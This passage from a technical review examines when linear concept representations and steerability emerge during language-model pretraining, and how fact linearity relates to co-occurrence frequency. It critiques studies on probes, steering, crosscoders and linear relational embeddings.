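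*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that model size had only a weak effect on how closely distances between the tokens of a prompt resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Any four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. Adding the two distances within each split gives three sums, and on a tree the two largest are equal. Half of the gap between them, divided by the largest distance in the set, measures how far the points are from a tree. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the median of this measure in the final layer fell by 0.029 in the Qwen2.5 base models and rose by 0.035 in the versions specialised for mathematics. Medians varied more among models of similar size, ranging from 0.429 to 0.633 at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

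These numbers don't fit the measure's definition, however. With straight-line distances, which the study says it used, the measure's maximum is only about 0.29, reached when the four points are the corners of a square. Leaving out the factor of one half would raise the maximum to 0.59, still far below the medians of about 0.995 that the study reports for middle layers. Until this discrepancy is explained, the weak effect of size is hard to interpret. Even a corrected measure would not provide evidence about concept directions, because it would describe how the tokens of one prompt are arranged, not how activations move when a concept changes.

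*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by checking whether texts that are close together in one model are also close together in another. The agreement score is about 0.53 over all texts but only about 0.10 among each text's nearest 0.5% of neighbours. Two models can therefore arrange texts similarly overall but differ in which texts they place closest together. These scores don't directly measure whether either model represents a given concept along a consistent direction.

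One of these measures does resemble the abstraction score. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) measured how the final-layer activation changed from the start to the end of written reasoning, then averaged the cosine between each change and the mean change. For legal problems, this average rose from 0.72 in Llama 3 8B to 0.94 in Llama 3.1 70B, so the changes point in more similar directions in the larger model. But because each change spans a whole answer, the greater similarity may reflect a more uniform way of writing legal answers rather than any legal concept.

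Anderson also counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation. Between the 8B model and the larger one, the count for law fell from 501 to 274, while science barely changed (237 to 235) and mathematics stayed at 501. Anderson concludes that size reorganises legal reasoning and leaves mathematical reasoning unchanged. But the count was 501 for both law at 8B and mathematics at both sizes, which suggests that 501 may be the highest count the method could give. If so, the actual number of dimensions for mathematics could have risen or fallen without the measurement showing it.

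## When do linear concepts appear during pretraining?

Linear probes can detect many concepts within the first few percent of pretraining, and their accuracy changes little afterwards. The evidence on steering is less consistent. In one 7B model, steering towards anger had little effect until about 68% of the way through training. In a smaller model, a different kind of steering corrected most of the model's errors before the 6% mark. The experiments differed in how they set steering strength and prepared the checkpoints, which could explain much of this gap. Concept directions also keep rotating long after probes can detect the concepts.

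### What probes can read early on

Researchers usually date a checkpoint by its training step, where one step is one update of the model's parameters. Most of the evidence here comes from Pythia and OLMo-2 1B, which both process about 2.1 million tokens per step. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps, or 300 billion tokens, while OLMo-2 1B trains for about 2.2 trillion tokens.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of this kind in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They took 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7B model, and trained a probe on each of its 32 layers at every checkpoint. The probes classified sentences by five properties, including whether an answer was true, whether a statement was toxic and whether the text contained deliberate typos. Accuracy rose over the early checkpoints, then fluctuated for the rest of training, and was highest in the middle layers. Amber's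 checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart, so the timing of the rise is known only roughly. Some of the tasks also require little understanding of a sentence, such as detecting the typos, which were random switches between upper and lower case.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines early training more closely, using 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B taken every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The tasks consist of minimal pairs, and the probes use activations averaged over all the tokens in a sentence. The table gives probe accuracies averaged over the model's 16 layers and, for comparison, the accuracy of a classifier based only on which words a sentence contains.

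| Task | What differs within a pair | Words alone | Probe reaches 0.70 | Probe at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 0.86 | Step 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 0.80 | Step 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Morality in context | Lied to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother | 0.63 | Step 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 0.59 | Step 6,000 | 0.77 |

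The probe reaches 0.70 accuracy earlier on tasks where the word-based classifier does better. For moral words, the probe's accuracy at step 1,000 is 0.76, below the word-based classifier's 0.86. So the early result shows only that activations distinguish words like "betrayed" from words like "greeted", not that they represent a concept of wrongdoing.

The 0.70 threshold also exaggerates the differences in timing, because it lies less than halfway from chance to the final accuracy for the first two tasks but almost three quarters of the way for the other two. The step at which a probe reaches 0.70 varies with how the data is split. For morality in context, it was step 4,000 with two splits and step 7,000 with two others. Reblitz-Richardson used only one split for grammar, so it isn't clear whether grammar or morality in context comes first.

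A transfer test gives better evidence that the model represents morality in context. The pairs come in four types, which vary an action's motive, its target, its consequence or the role of the person affected. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of the words that distinguish the pairs. Accuracy rose from 0.55 before training to 0.67 at step 2,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, then stayed near that level, reaching 0.85 in the finished model. The word-based classifier scored 0.60. So within the first 1% of its training, this model forms a direction that works across several kinds of sentence. Accuracy on this test passes 0.70 at step 3,000, earlier than in the table, which uses the same sentences. This may be because the table's figure averages over all layers, including those that encode the concept weakly.

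It is unclear whether the plateau at 0.77 reflects a limit of the model or of the probe, but a result from Pythia 1B gives a reason to suspect the probe. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tested whether that model gives a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject. Its accuracy exceeded 90% after only 4 billion tokens, or about 2,000 steps. The models and tests differ, but it would be surprising if OLMo-2 1B had learned much less grammar after 76 billion tokens. A grammatical error may affect the activations at only a few tokens, so averaging over the whole sentence would dilute its effect.

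### Does anything change after accuracy levels off?

A probe's accuracy can stay the same while the two classes move further apart. Reblitz-Richardson detects such changes by measuring what he calls fragility. He trains a probe on ordinary activations, then adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the test activations. The critical noise is the lowest tested σ at which accuracy drops below 0.6, so a higher value means a more robust representation.

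Critical noise is closely related to the distance between the activations and the probe's boundary. If every test example is on the correct side at the same distance m, the probe's accuracy under noise with standard deviation σ is Φ(m/σ). Accuracy falls to 0.6, the level that defines critical noise, when σ is about 4m.

For moral words, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed near 0.95. This drop could reflect smaller activations rather than a more fragile representation. Halving every activation would also halve the distances to the boundary and the critical noise, without changing how well separated the classes are relative to the size of the activations. Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated the measurement after rescaling each layer to a standard size at each checkpoint, and the critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to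 15.0. The results on morality in context are similar.

So most of the change in fragility after accuracy levels off comes from the scale of the activations. The two versions of the measurement imply that activations shrank roughly fourfold between steps 4,000 and 36,000. Correcting for scale removes most of the evidence that fragility reveals continuing change in pretraining, but the measure may still be useful for comparing models at a matched scale. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on a text by Darwin. All three versions had a peak probe accuracy of about 0.75. After correcting for scale, the version trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise (1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87), although the confidence interval for its difference from the fables version barely excluded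 zero.

### Information that only larger models develop

The tasks so far concern knowledge that a model can build up over training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* instead tests information that the model must get from the prompt. Each prompt lists six entities with a task for each, adds some distracting text and asks for the task of one entity. The pairings change in every trial, so the model can't rely on memory. A probe reads the answer from a middle layer at the last token. Guessing at random among the six tasks would give an accuracy of 0.167.

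In Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, probe accuracy rises during training to the 0.65–0.71 range reported earlier. In the 160M and 410M models, accuracy shows no reliable trend and ends near chance. More training therefore did not make up for smaller size, at least within Pythia's 300 billion training tokens.

The comparison leaves out Pythia 2.8B because some of its published checkpoints contain duplicate weights. Results from OLMo-2 suggest a similar rise at 1B and 13B, but the code that produced them is missing from the release, so nobody can check how the layer was chosen. Other files behind the revised analysis are not yet public. The 1.4B and 6.9B trends are also based on only seven checkpoints each. A separately written implementation, run on every public checkpoint of the 1.4B model, found the same upward trend, but its values rose from 0.26 to 0.97. The rise is more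 certain than its final height, which depends on details such as the choice of layer.

### Steering towards anger

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested when steering begins to work in CrystalCoder, a 7B model. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They took checkpoints about 7% of training apart and fine-tuned each one briefly on the same dialogue data. Without this step, a checkpoint might answer an insult with a review of an album.
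2. They wrote short scenarios that evoke different emotions, such as someone cutting in front of you in a queue. They paired each angry scenario with one for another emotion and took the difference between the two activations at the last token. The steering direction was the first principal component of these differences.
3. They multiplied this direction by 40 and added it to the activations at the top ten layers, using the same strength at every checkpoint.
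4. They asked ChatGPT to rate how angry the replies were. The rating prompt included a steered reply from the fully fine-tuned final model as an example of a 10.

Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the ratings rose sharply. The model could express anger before then when a prompt called for it. Fear became steerable at a similar stage, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded more weakly.

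She and colleagues also steered the model towards correct answers on four multiple-choice datasets. Steering reduced accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. On two of the datasets, it helped only at the final checkpoint. They conclude that linear steerability is a separate ability that develops after a model can represent and express a concept.

### Could the method cause the delay?

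If activations grow during training, a steering vector of fixed length becomes smaller relative to them. For example, a vector of length 40 is 40% as long as an activation of length 100, but only 10% as long as one of length 400. This would tend to make steering less effective at later checkpoints, which is the opposite of what She and colleagues found.

This argument fails if the steering was too strong at the early checkpoints. In the final chat model, adding happiness to fifteen layers at a strength of 60 produced a string of exclamations about sharing and sunny weather. If early activations were smaller, a strength of 40 might have broken the replies similarly, and ChatGPT would have detected little anger in them. The early drop in accuracy on multiple-choice questions is consistent with this. The argument could also fail if activations shrink during training, as they seem to in OLMo-2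 1B, because the same vector might then be too weak early on and strong enough later.

She and colleagues do not report the size of the activations at each checkpoint, and they show examples at different strengths only for the final chat model. In discussing limitations, they describe about 10 as the best strength for the Crystal models, but their method uses 40. Trying several strengths at every checkpoint would show whether the delay remains.

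The fine-tuning is a less likely explanation. It could create a delay if later checkpoints suddenly learned more from the same dialogue data. On a set of science questions, however, fine-tuning improved accuracy by between 0 and 2.7 percentage points across the checkpoints, with no jump near 68%. This is only indirect evidence, because answering science questions is very different from producing an angry reply. (The amount of fine-tuning is also unclear. She and colleagues describe using a tenth of a dataset with 458 million tokens, but the settings they list amount to only about half a million tokens.)

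The way they extracted the direction may matter more. The first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, can change abruptly even when the model changes gradually. Suppose an unrelated property contributes a variance of 1 to the differences, while emotion's variance along a perpendicular direction grows steadily from 0.5 to 1.5. When emotion's variance passes 1, the first principal component turns by 90°. Before that point, steering along the first component changes the unrelated property and produces no anger, even though the model already has a direction for anger. She and colleagues found that at early checkpoints the first component explained about as much variation as the next few, which is when such a switch is most likely. A difference of means wouldn't switch abruptly in this way. They report that the two methods can give similar maps of how strongly activations align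 with the direction, but they did not compare how well the two directions steer.

*Decodable In-Context State* includes a steering experiment that avoids several of these problems. It uses Pythia's checkpoints without fine-tuning, scales each added vector to half the activation's length, and counts a success only when the model changes a wrong answer to the correct one. The steering direction comes from the probe's weights and points from the model's wrong answer towards a target. The target is the correct answer in one condition and the answer the probe reads from the activation in another. The table gives the share of wrong answers that steering corrected.

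| Model | Step | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

By step 8,000, less than 6% of the way through training, the 1.4B model responds to the correct direction almost as well as it ever will. The second condition alone would suggest that steerability develops much later, but the probe often chose the wrong target at step 8,000. At 6.9B, the response to the correct target also improves substantially after that point. (The steered layer varies between checkpoints, which may affect these comparisons.)

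Something similar may have happened with anger: the early checkpoints might respond well to a good anger direction, even though the method for finding one works only on later checkpoints. Applying directions from one checkpoint to another would help test this, and Qian and colleagues did part of it. They took a truthfulness direction from the Amber checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of Amber's finished chat model. The share of truthful answers to a set of misleading questions rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction from the chat model itself. So a direction from halfway through pretraining can be good enough to steer the later model. However, they tested truthfulness rather than anger, and they chose the layer and strength by searching for settings that worked well.

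### How directions move between checkpoints

She and her colleagues measured the cosine between the emotion directions in layer 28 for every pair of checkpoints. The cosine dropped suddenly near the point where steering began to work, and it dropped earlier for emotions that became steerable earlier. They describe the early directions as mostly noise. But two random directions would be almost perpendicular, so their cosine would already be near zero before the drop. A drop suggests instead that early checkpoints shared some other direction, as they would if the first principal component switched from one property to another. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so unless researchers fix it at each checkpoint, the cosine can flip from 0.9 to −0.9 without any change in the model.

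Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed tens of thousands of directions at once. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. A crosscoder is a network that learns to reconstruct the activations of every checkpoint from one shared list of features:

a_t ≈ b_t + f₁d₁,t + f₂d₂,t + …

Here a_t is the activation for some token at checkpoint t, and b_t is a constant vector. The numbers f₁, f₂, … measure how active each feature is on that token. They are the same for all checkpoints, and most of them are zero. The vector d₁,t represents the first feature at checkpoint t. Its length shows how strongly the feature is present, and comparing its direction between checkpoints shows how far the feature has rotated. The crosscoder finds these features without labels, so they may not be concepts a researcher would choose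 to probe.

Most features that emerge during training begin to form around step 1,000. Their directions before and after this step are nearly perpendicular. The directions rotate more slowly after that, and the final ones still resemble those from just after step 1,000.

Ge and colleagues describe step 1,000 as a turning point for feature directions. For features that don't exist before then, this adds little to the finding that they form around that time. A feature absent from a checkpoint has a vector of almost zero length there, and the direction of such a short vector is close to arbitrary. The slow rotation of the directions afterwards is more informative because the features are present throughout.

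Bayazit and colleagues found that in OLMo 1B, an earlier model than OLMo-2, accuracy on subject–verb agreement mostly levels off at 33 billion tokens, but activations for the same sentences continue to change up to 3 trillion. They also trained crosscoders on a few checkpoints of Pythia 1B and estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's choice of verb. Some features that mattered after 1 billion tokens detected fragments of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people mattered mainly after 4 billion. The contributions of other features rose and fell. For example, one that detects the fragment "man" contributed after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all after 4 billion.

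Researchers can't detect rotation from probe accuracy if they fit a new probe at every checkpoint, because each probe learns the concept's current direction. An old probe loses accuracy when the direction rotates, just as a probe does in a new context where the direction is different. *Decodable In-Context State* reports an example from later training, when a model was rewarded for writing correct code. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted along the way fell only to 0.792. Anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model would therefore need to recheck the probe after further training.

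### Sudden or gradual?

Some features appear abruptly and others build up slowly. Ge and colleagues measured the time from a feature's first appearance to its peak and found a wide range. Features that respond to the previous token form between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence mostly form between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For 100 randomly chosen features, a language model's ratings of complexity had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, so more complex features tend to peak later, but with many exceptions. (Facts may also depend on how often their subject and object occur together, and a toy model of truth learns in two phases, both of which later sections explain.)

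The crosscoder may make some of these features seem to appear more abruptly than they do. Its training penalizes the length of each feature's vector, which pushes the vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature contributes little. A feature that starts slowly could therefore look completely absent at early checkpoints.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make a stronger claim about sudden change. They trained larger models on labels from a weaker model and asked when they become more accurate than their teacher. Using 154 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, they conclude that this ability emerges through a "phase transition". It is absent from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, then improves progressively before levelling off. Progressive improvement isn't obviously a phase transition. The number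 of checkpoints is also a misleading measure of time, because Pythia's are much closer together at the start. Twenty come before step 10,000, so the first 15 all fall within the first 7% of training.

They also report that ordinary probe accuracy predicts this ability well, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on one dataset. This is less surprising given that they froze the larger model and trained only a linear layer on top, so the "student" was itself a linear probe trained on noisy labels.

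The choice of measure can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose that the log-odds of an angry reply under steering are −3 halfway through training and rise steadily by 1.8 with each further tenth. The share of angry replies would be 5% at the halfway point, 23% at 60%, 65% at 70% and 92% at 80%. A plot of these shares would show a sharp transition even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate. This is another reason to measure steering by the gap between the log probabilities of two answers.

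Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely any of these measures can time a concept's appearance. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a rise that fits within one interval could have taken 50 steps or 900. Reblitz-Richardson describes the probes for moral words and sentiment as going from chance to their plateau within one such interval. But his figures for moral words are 0.59 at step 0, 0.76 at step 1,000 and about 0.94 at step 4,000, so that rise takes longer than one interval.

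How sudden a change looks also depends on the time axis. Pythia 1B's accuracy on verb agreement rises from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. This looks like a jump on a linear axis, where it takes up about 1% of training, but gradual on a logarithmic axis, because the amount of data grows thirtyfold. For in-context information, the second implementation's probe on Pythia 1.4B was already above chance at the first checkpoint tested, so those data don't show when it first became detectable.

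Anger in CrystalCoder is the hardest case to judge, because consecutive checkpoints are about 7% of training apart. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements of OLMo-2 1B cover only the first 3.5% of that model's training, about half of one such gap, and all four onsets occur in that span.

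## Why do some facts get a linear representation and others not?

Facts are more likely to have a linear representation if their subject and object often appear together in the training data. Across 25 kinds of fact, the correlation between joint appearances and a measure of linearity is 0.82. Once the average pair has appeared together about 1,100 to 4,400 times, depending on the model, the representation is almost always close to linear, even early in training. If frequency is the cause, longer training makes more facts linear because the model sees each of them more often. But none of the studies below tested this by changing the data, and the evidence on model size comes from only three models.

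Jack Merullo and colleagues first presented the correlation between corpus frequency and linearity in a workshop paper, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, and published a fuller version in 2025. They measured linearity with linear relational embeddings (LREs), which are affine maps that approximate a model's own computation.

### Building and testing an LRE

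Write F for the calculation that takes GPT-J from its activation s at the last token of "Miles Davis" to the final activation o, from which it predicts "trumpet" as his instrument. F is nonlinear, but close to any one subject s₀ it behaves like

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in o changes with one number in s. If F were exactly affine, J would be the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues calculate J for eight subjects and average the results:

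W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

They found that this W underestimates how far o moves from one subject to another, so they multiplied W by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J), which makes the full map βWs + b. They attribute the underestimate to layer normalization, which rescales activations and so hides changes in their length.

Faithfulness, or how often the map and the model agree on the next token, can be misleading early in training. If an early checkpoint predicts "the" after every prompt, a map that ignores the subject and always outputs "the" is 100% faithful, even though the model has learned nothing about instruments. Merullo and colleagues therefore prefer a second measure, causality, when they compare checkpoints.

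Causality tests whether the map can be run backwards to change the model's answer. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, a researcher takes the final activation o′ of someone who does play the guitar, such as Cat Stevens, and calculates the edit

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The researcher adds Δs to the activation for Miles Davis and then runs the later layers. Causality is the share of such edits that succeed.

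Hernandez and colleagues invert only the strongest directions of W, because the exact inverse can put most of an edit into directions that hardly affect the output. Suppose that W doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.01. To move the output by (1, 0.1), the exact inverse moves the input by (0.5, 10), almost entirely along the second coordinate. Inverting only the strongest direction gives (0.5, 0).

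Causality is also easier to score well on than faithfulness. In GPT-J it was higher for almost every relation, though the two were closely correlated (0.84) when Hernandez and colleagues chose the settings that maximised causality. Merullo and colleagues may have used a looser test of causality, since they list a separate "hard" version that counts an edit only if the new object becomes the model's top prediction. They call a relation nearly perfectly linear when its causality exceeds 0.9, but a score that high shows only that edits using the map usually work, and the map may reproduce the model's answers less than 90% of the time.

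### What the map reads

An LRE works only after the early layers have added information to the subject's activation. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the method to the subject's raw embedding, faithfulness dropped sharply. An LRE can also fail if the activation comes from too late in the network. For the sport an athlete plays, the LRE worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, and then faithfulness collapsed. They suggest that late layers discard facts about the subject to make room for the next-token prediction. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came straight after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the late layers.

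A model can encode a fact linearly even when it gives a wrong answer. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then ask for the capital again. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time, while an LRE applied to its representation of the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54% of the time.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder and colleagues later tested the map's two parts separately. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and fitted one LRE for each relation on OLMo 3 7B. The capital map produced the correct capital for 12 countries. They then kept its constant b but replaced the subject-dependent part, βWs, with the one from the largest-city map. This combination also produced 12 correct capitals, while b alone produced none. The constant therefore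 seems to determine which kind of answer comes out, while the subject's activation supplies the particular city. When the subject-dependent part came from a currency map instead, only 6 capitals were correct.

On this account, a relation has a good LRE if the subject's activation already encodes the answer in an accessible form. Merullo and colleagues asked whether this depends on the training data.

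### Counting joint appearances

They used 25 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are "Antarctica". They fitted an LRE for each relation on OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they repeated this at eight checkpoints, ranging from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training.

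Hernandez and colleagues required the model to get the eight fitting examples right. Merullo and colleagues dropped this requirement, which let them compare checkpoints using the same eight examples. Examples that the model got wrong worked about as well for fitting.

OLMo's developers released tools for recreating the exact batches of text used in training. Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens of these batches for every subject and object, and counted a co-occurrence whenever both names appeared in the same training sequence. This gave them counts for each checkpoint as well as for the whole run. For GPT-J, they had to count co-occurrences within whole documents instead, but on OLMo the two methods agreed closely.

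A co-occurrence is only a proxy for a statement of the fact. A sequence that contains "France" and "Paris" counts whether or not it includes the fact that Paris is the capital, and it counts equally towards the fact that Paris is France's largest city.

### The thresholds

Causality correlated more strongly with co-occurrence (0.82) than with subject frequency (0.66) or object frequency (0.59). Merullo and colleagues also looked for the average co-occurrence count above which causality stays above 0.9. The last two columns of the table show how common a relation must be to reach that count by a given point in training, assuming its pairs appear at a steady rate.

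| Model | Co-occurrences per pair, on average | To reach this by 41 billion tokens | To reach this by 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 1,097 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 | once per 21 million tokens | once per 1 billion tokens |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 | once per 9 million tokens | once per 450 million tokens |

The workshop paper's abstract gives one range, 1,000 to 2,000, for the two larger models together. This matches the table but doesn't show that GPT-J has the lower figure.

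The thresholds apply at every checkpoint. Relations common enough to pass them within 41 billion tokens already have high causality at that point, so training time seems to matter because it raises co-occurrence counts. By the last checkpoint, OLMo-7B has seen about 49 times as much text as at the first, so relations up to about 49 times rarer can pass. A relation can still have a good LRE with fewer co-occurrences than the threshold.

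A relation's average can also be high when most of its pairs are rare. If one famous pair appears together 200,000 times and 99 others appear 10 times each, the average is about 2,010, just above OLMo-7B's threshold. The threshold applies to the relation as a whole, so it doesn't mean that a particular fact becomes linear at its two-thousandth mention.

### Stars and constellations

A model can recall a fact without representing it linearly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the relation's causality score is only 44%. Frequency predicts this low score, although accuracy does not, because stars and their constellations appear together only about 21 times on average in the whole dataset. At that rate, the dataset would need about 190 trillion tokens for the relation to reach OLMo-7B's frequency threshold for linearity.

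Another possible explanation is that some stars have catalogue names that include an abbreviation of the constellation. In "rho01 Cnc", for example, "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation of Cancer. With five examples to follow, a model could answer by expanding the abbreviation instead of recalling a fact about the star. The subject's activation might then contain little about the constellation, however often the star and constellation appeared together. These names are also ambiguous. When Rohweder and colleagues read out what OLMo 3 7B associates with "rho01 Cnc", the top answers included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

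Most relations show no such gap. In the final OLMo-7B model, causality and five-example accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average. Sometimes causality rises first. For foods and their countries of origin, it reached 65% when accuracy was still 42%.

### Do larger models need fewer examples?

The co-occurrence threshold for a linear representation is 2.2 times as high in OLMo-1B as in OLMo-7B. If size causes this difference, larger models would represent more facts linearly even when trained on the same text. But the threshold is also 1.8 times as high in OLMo-7B as in GPT-J, which is slightly smaller, so differences between model families can change it almost as much as the sevenfold difference in size. The two OLMo models also come from separate releases, so they may differ in more than size. Merullo and colleagues say only that scale may affect the threshold, and three models are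 too few to support a stronger claim.

The thresholds are rough, since each one depends on where a few of the 25 relations happen to lie. A stronger test would use one family of models in many sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia was designed this way, and its training data are public.

### Is frequency the cause?

The checkpoints rule out the simplest alternative, that relations become linear merely because the model has trained for longer. If that were so, rare relations late in training should be at least as linear as common ones early on, and they aren't. But common relations may also be easier to represent linearly for some reason other than their frequency, and the checkpoints don't rule this out.

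Whether a relation is represented linearly may depend on how many possible answers it has. Hernandez and colleagues found that the relations with the worst linear maps tend to have people or companies as answers, and suggested that sets this large are hard to encode linearly at a single layer. But answers shared by many subjects are also likely to be common in text, so the effects of the number of answers and their frequency are hard to separate. The number of answers also affects faithfulness in more trivial ways. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo 3 7B which university each of 91 people attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of them, and a map can reproduce that token without encoding where anyone studied.

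Rohweder and colleagues also repeated part of the frequency analysis on OLMo 3 7B, with 28 relations. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with how often the object appeared. The co-occurrence correlation is much lower than the original 0.82, and it is now the weaker of the two. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the new analysis used faithfulness instead of causality, counted whole documents and calculated rank correlations. Sampling error is also large with so few relations. If the relations were independent, rough 95% intervals for the co-occurrence correlation would be 0.63 to 0.92 in the original analysis (taking it as one point per relation) and 0.10 to 0.71 in the new one. The results support a link between frequency and linearity, but they don't show precisely how strong it is or whether co-occurrence matters more than object frequency.

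A single scoring error can greatly change such correlations. In OLMo 3 7B, two relations, presidents' birth years and election years, first appeared to have perfect faithfulness because the tokenizer puts a space before each year as a separate token, and both the map and the model had correctly predicted that space. After Rohweder and colleagues fixed this, the two scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. Leaving the error in would have lowered their main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

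The main correlation is between faithfulness and salience, meaning how readily the model produces the answer from the subject alone, before the prompt asks for it. Rohweder and colleagues measured salience by giving the model only "[subject] is known for", applying averaged Jacobians to the subject's activation, and checking how highly the model's answer ranked. They also checked separately by letting the model write freely about each subject. It mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time, and the LREs for these relations had a faithfulness of 0.89 and 0.07, respectively.

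Salience predicts faithfulness better than any of their frequency counts, but both explanations could hold. If texts that mention Lyon usually mention France as well, training may make "France" easy to read from the model's activation for "Lyon". Frequency would then affect faithfulness through salience. The best frequency measures in their analysis fit this idea, since the share of a subject's documents that also mention the object predicted faithfulness about as well as the object's overall frequency (0.55 and 0.57).

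Comparing facts within one relation removes many of these confounders. The 22 countries in the swapping experiment come close to such a comparison, because the model itself can name all of their capitals. Nine were in the original dataset, and Rohweder and colleagues added 13 that are rarer in text. The map produced the correct capital for 7 of the original 9 and 5 of the added 13. Its errors on the rarer countries included repeating the country's name and answering "Paris" for Ivory Coast. The frequency account predicts this gap, though one at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

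### When the map fails

A low score may also reflect how the map was fitted. The Jacobian describes small changes around eight subjects, so an affine map that works well across all subjects could still exist. Hernandez and colleagues also fitted one by linear regression, which did worse, but they again used only eight examples, very few for activations with thousands of dimensions.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a linear probe on many more examples. The probe uses only the activation for a sentence to predict the probabilities that the model would give if asked a question about it, such as whether the sentence is in the past, present or future tense. Training minimises the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match. On tense, the divergence was about 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and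 0.23 for Gemma 2 2B. Valer and colleagues report that this method finds linear relations that LREs miss.

Their questions have only a few possible answers, so it remains open whether a trained map could also recover the names of chief executives. It is possible that rare relations are linear too and that the Jacobian method finds them less reliably. In that case, frequency would affect how well eight local approximations represent the whole relation, which is a narrower claim than Merullo and colleagues make. (The two models differ in family as well as size, so the gap between them is not evidence about scale.)

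### Testing the data directly

Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, predicting frequency from the quality of the maps. A regression trained on OLMo-7B estimated how often GPT-J's training data mention an object to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. From GPT-J to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. For co-occurrences on OLMo, the regression was barely better than guessing the average (68% and 67%), even though co-occurrence has the stronger correlation with causality. They suggest that the counts cluster too tightly around their average for the regression to improve on it.

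Errors in the counts could contribute. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the team "the Bills", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, addressed this by labelling the people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including mentions such as "the team", and training 12 models on the labelled text. When they retrieved many passages for an entity, the precision of ordinary text searches fell as low as 27%, while searches using their labels stayed above 97%. Merullo and colleagues required two names in the same passage, which should remove some false matches from their counts but not recover the missed mentions.

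Gottesman and colleagues found that their models recall facts better when the subject and object co-occur more often, and that larger models improve most on frequent pairs. But they measured recall, and the star example shows that recall can be high without a good LRE. Their models also learned more of the frequent facts during training but forgot them more often, so the number of co-occurrences seen so far may not reflect what a model retains at a given checkpoint.

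Training two copies of a model on nearly the same text, but giving one copy extra passages about some randomly chosen pairs, could settle the causal question. If causality rose for those pairs and not for others in the same relation, frequency would be the cause. The models from Gottesman and colleagues are small enough to make this experiment practical, because the largest has 1 billion parameters and the longest training run is 21.6 billion tokens. If OLMo-1B's threshold applied, each chosen pair would have to appear about once every 5 million tokens in that run. However, the 21.6 billion tokens come from six passes through the same text, and it is unknown whether training on one passage six times has as much effect as training on six different ones.

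## Why would linearity depend on size and training time?

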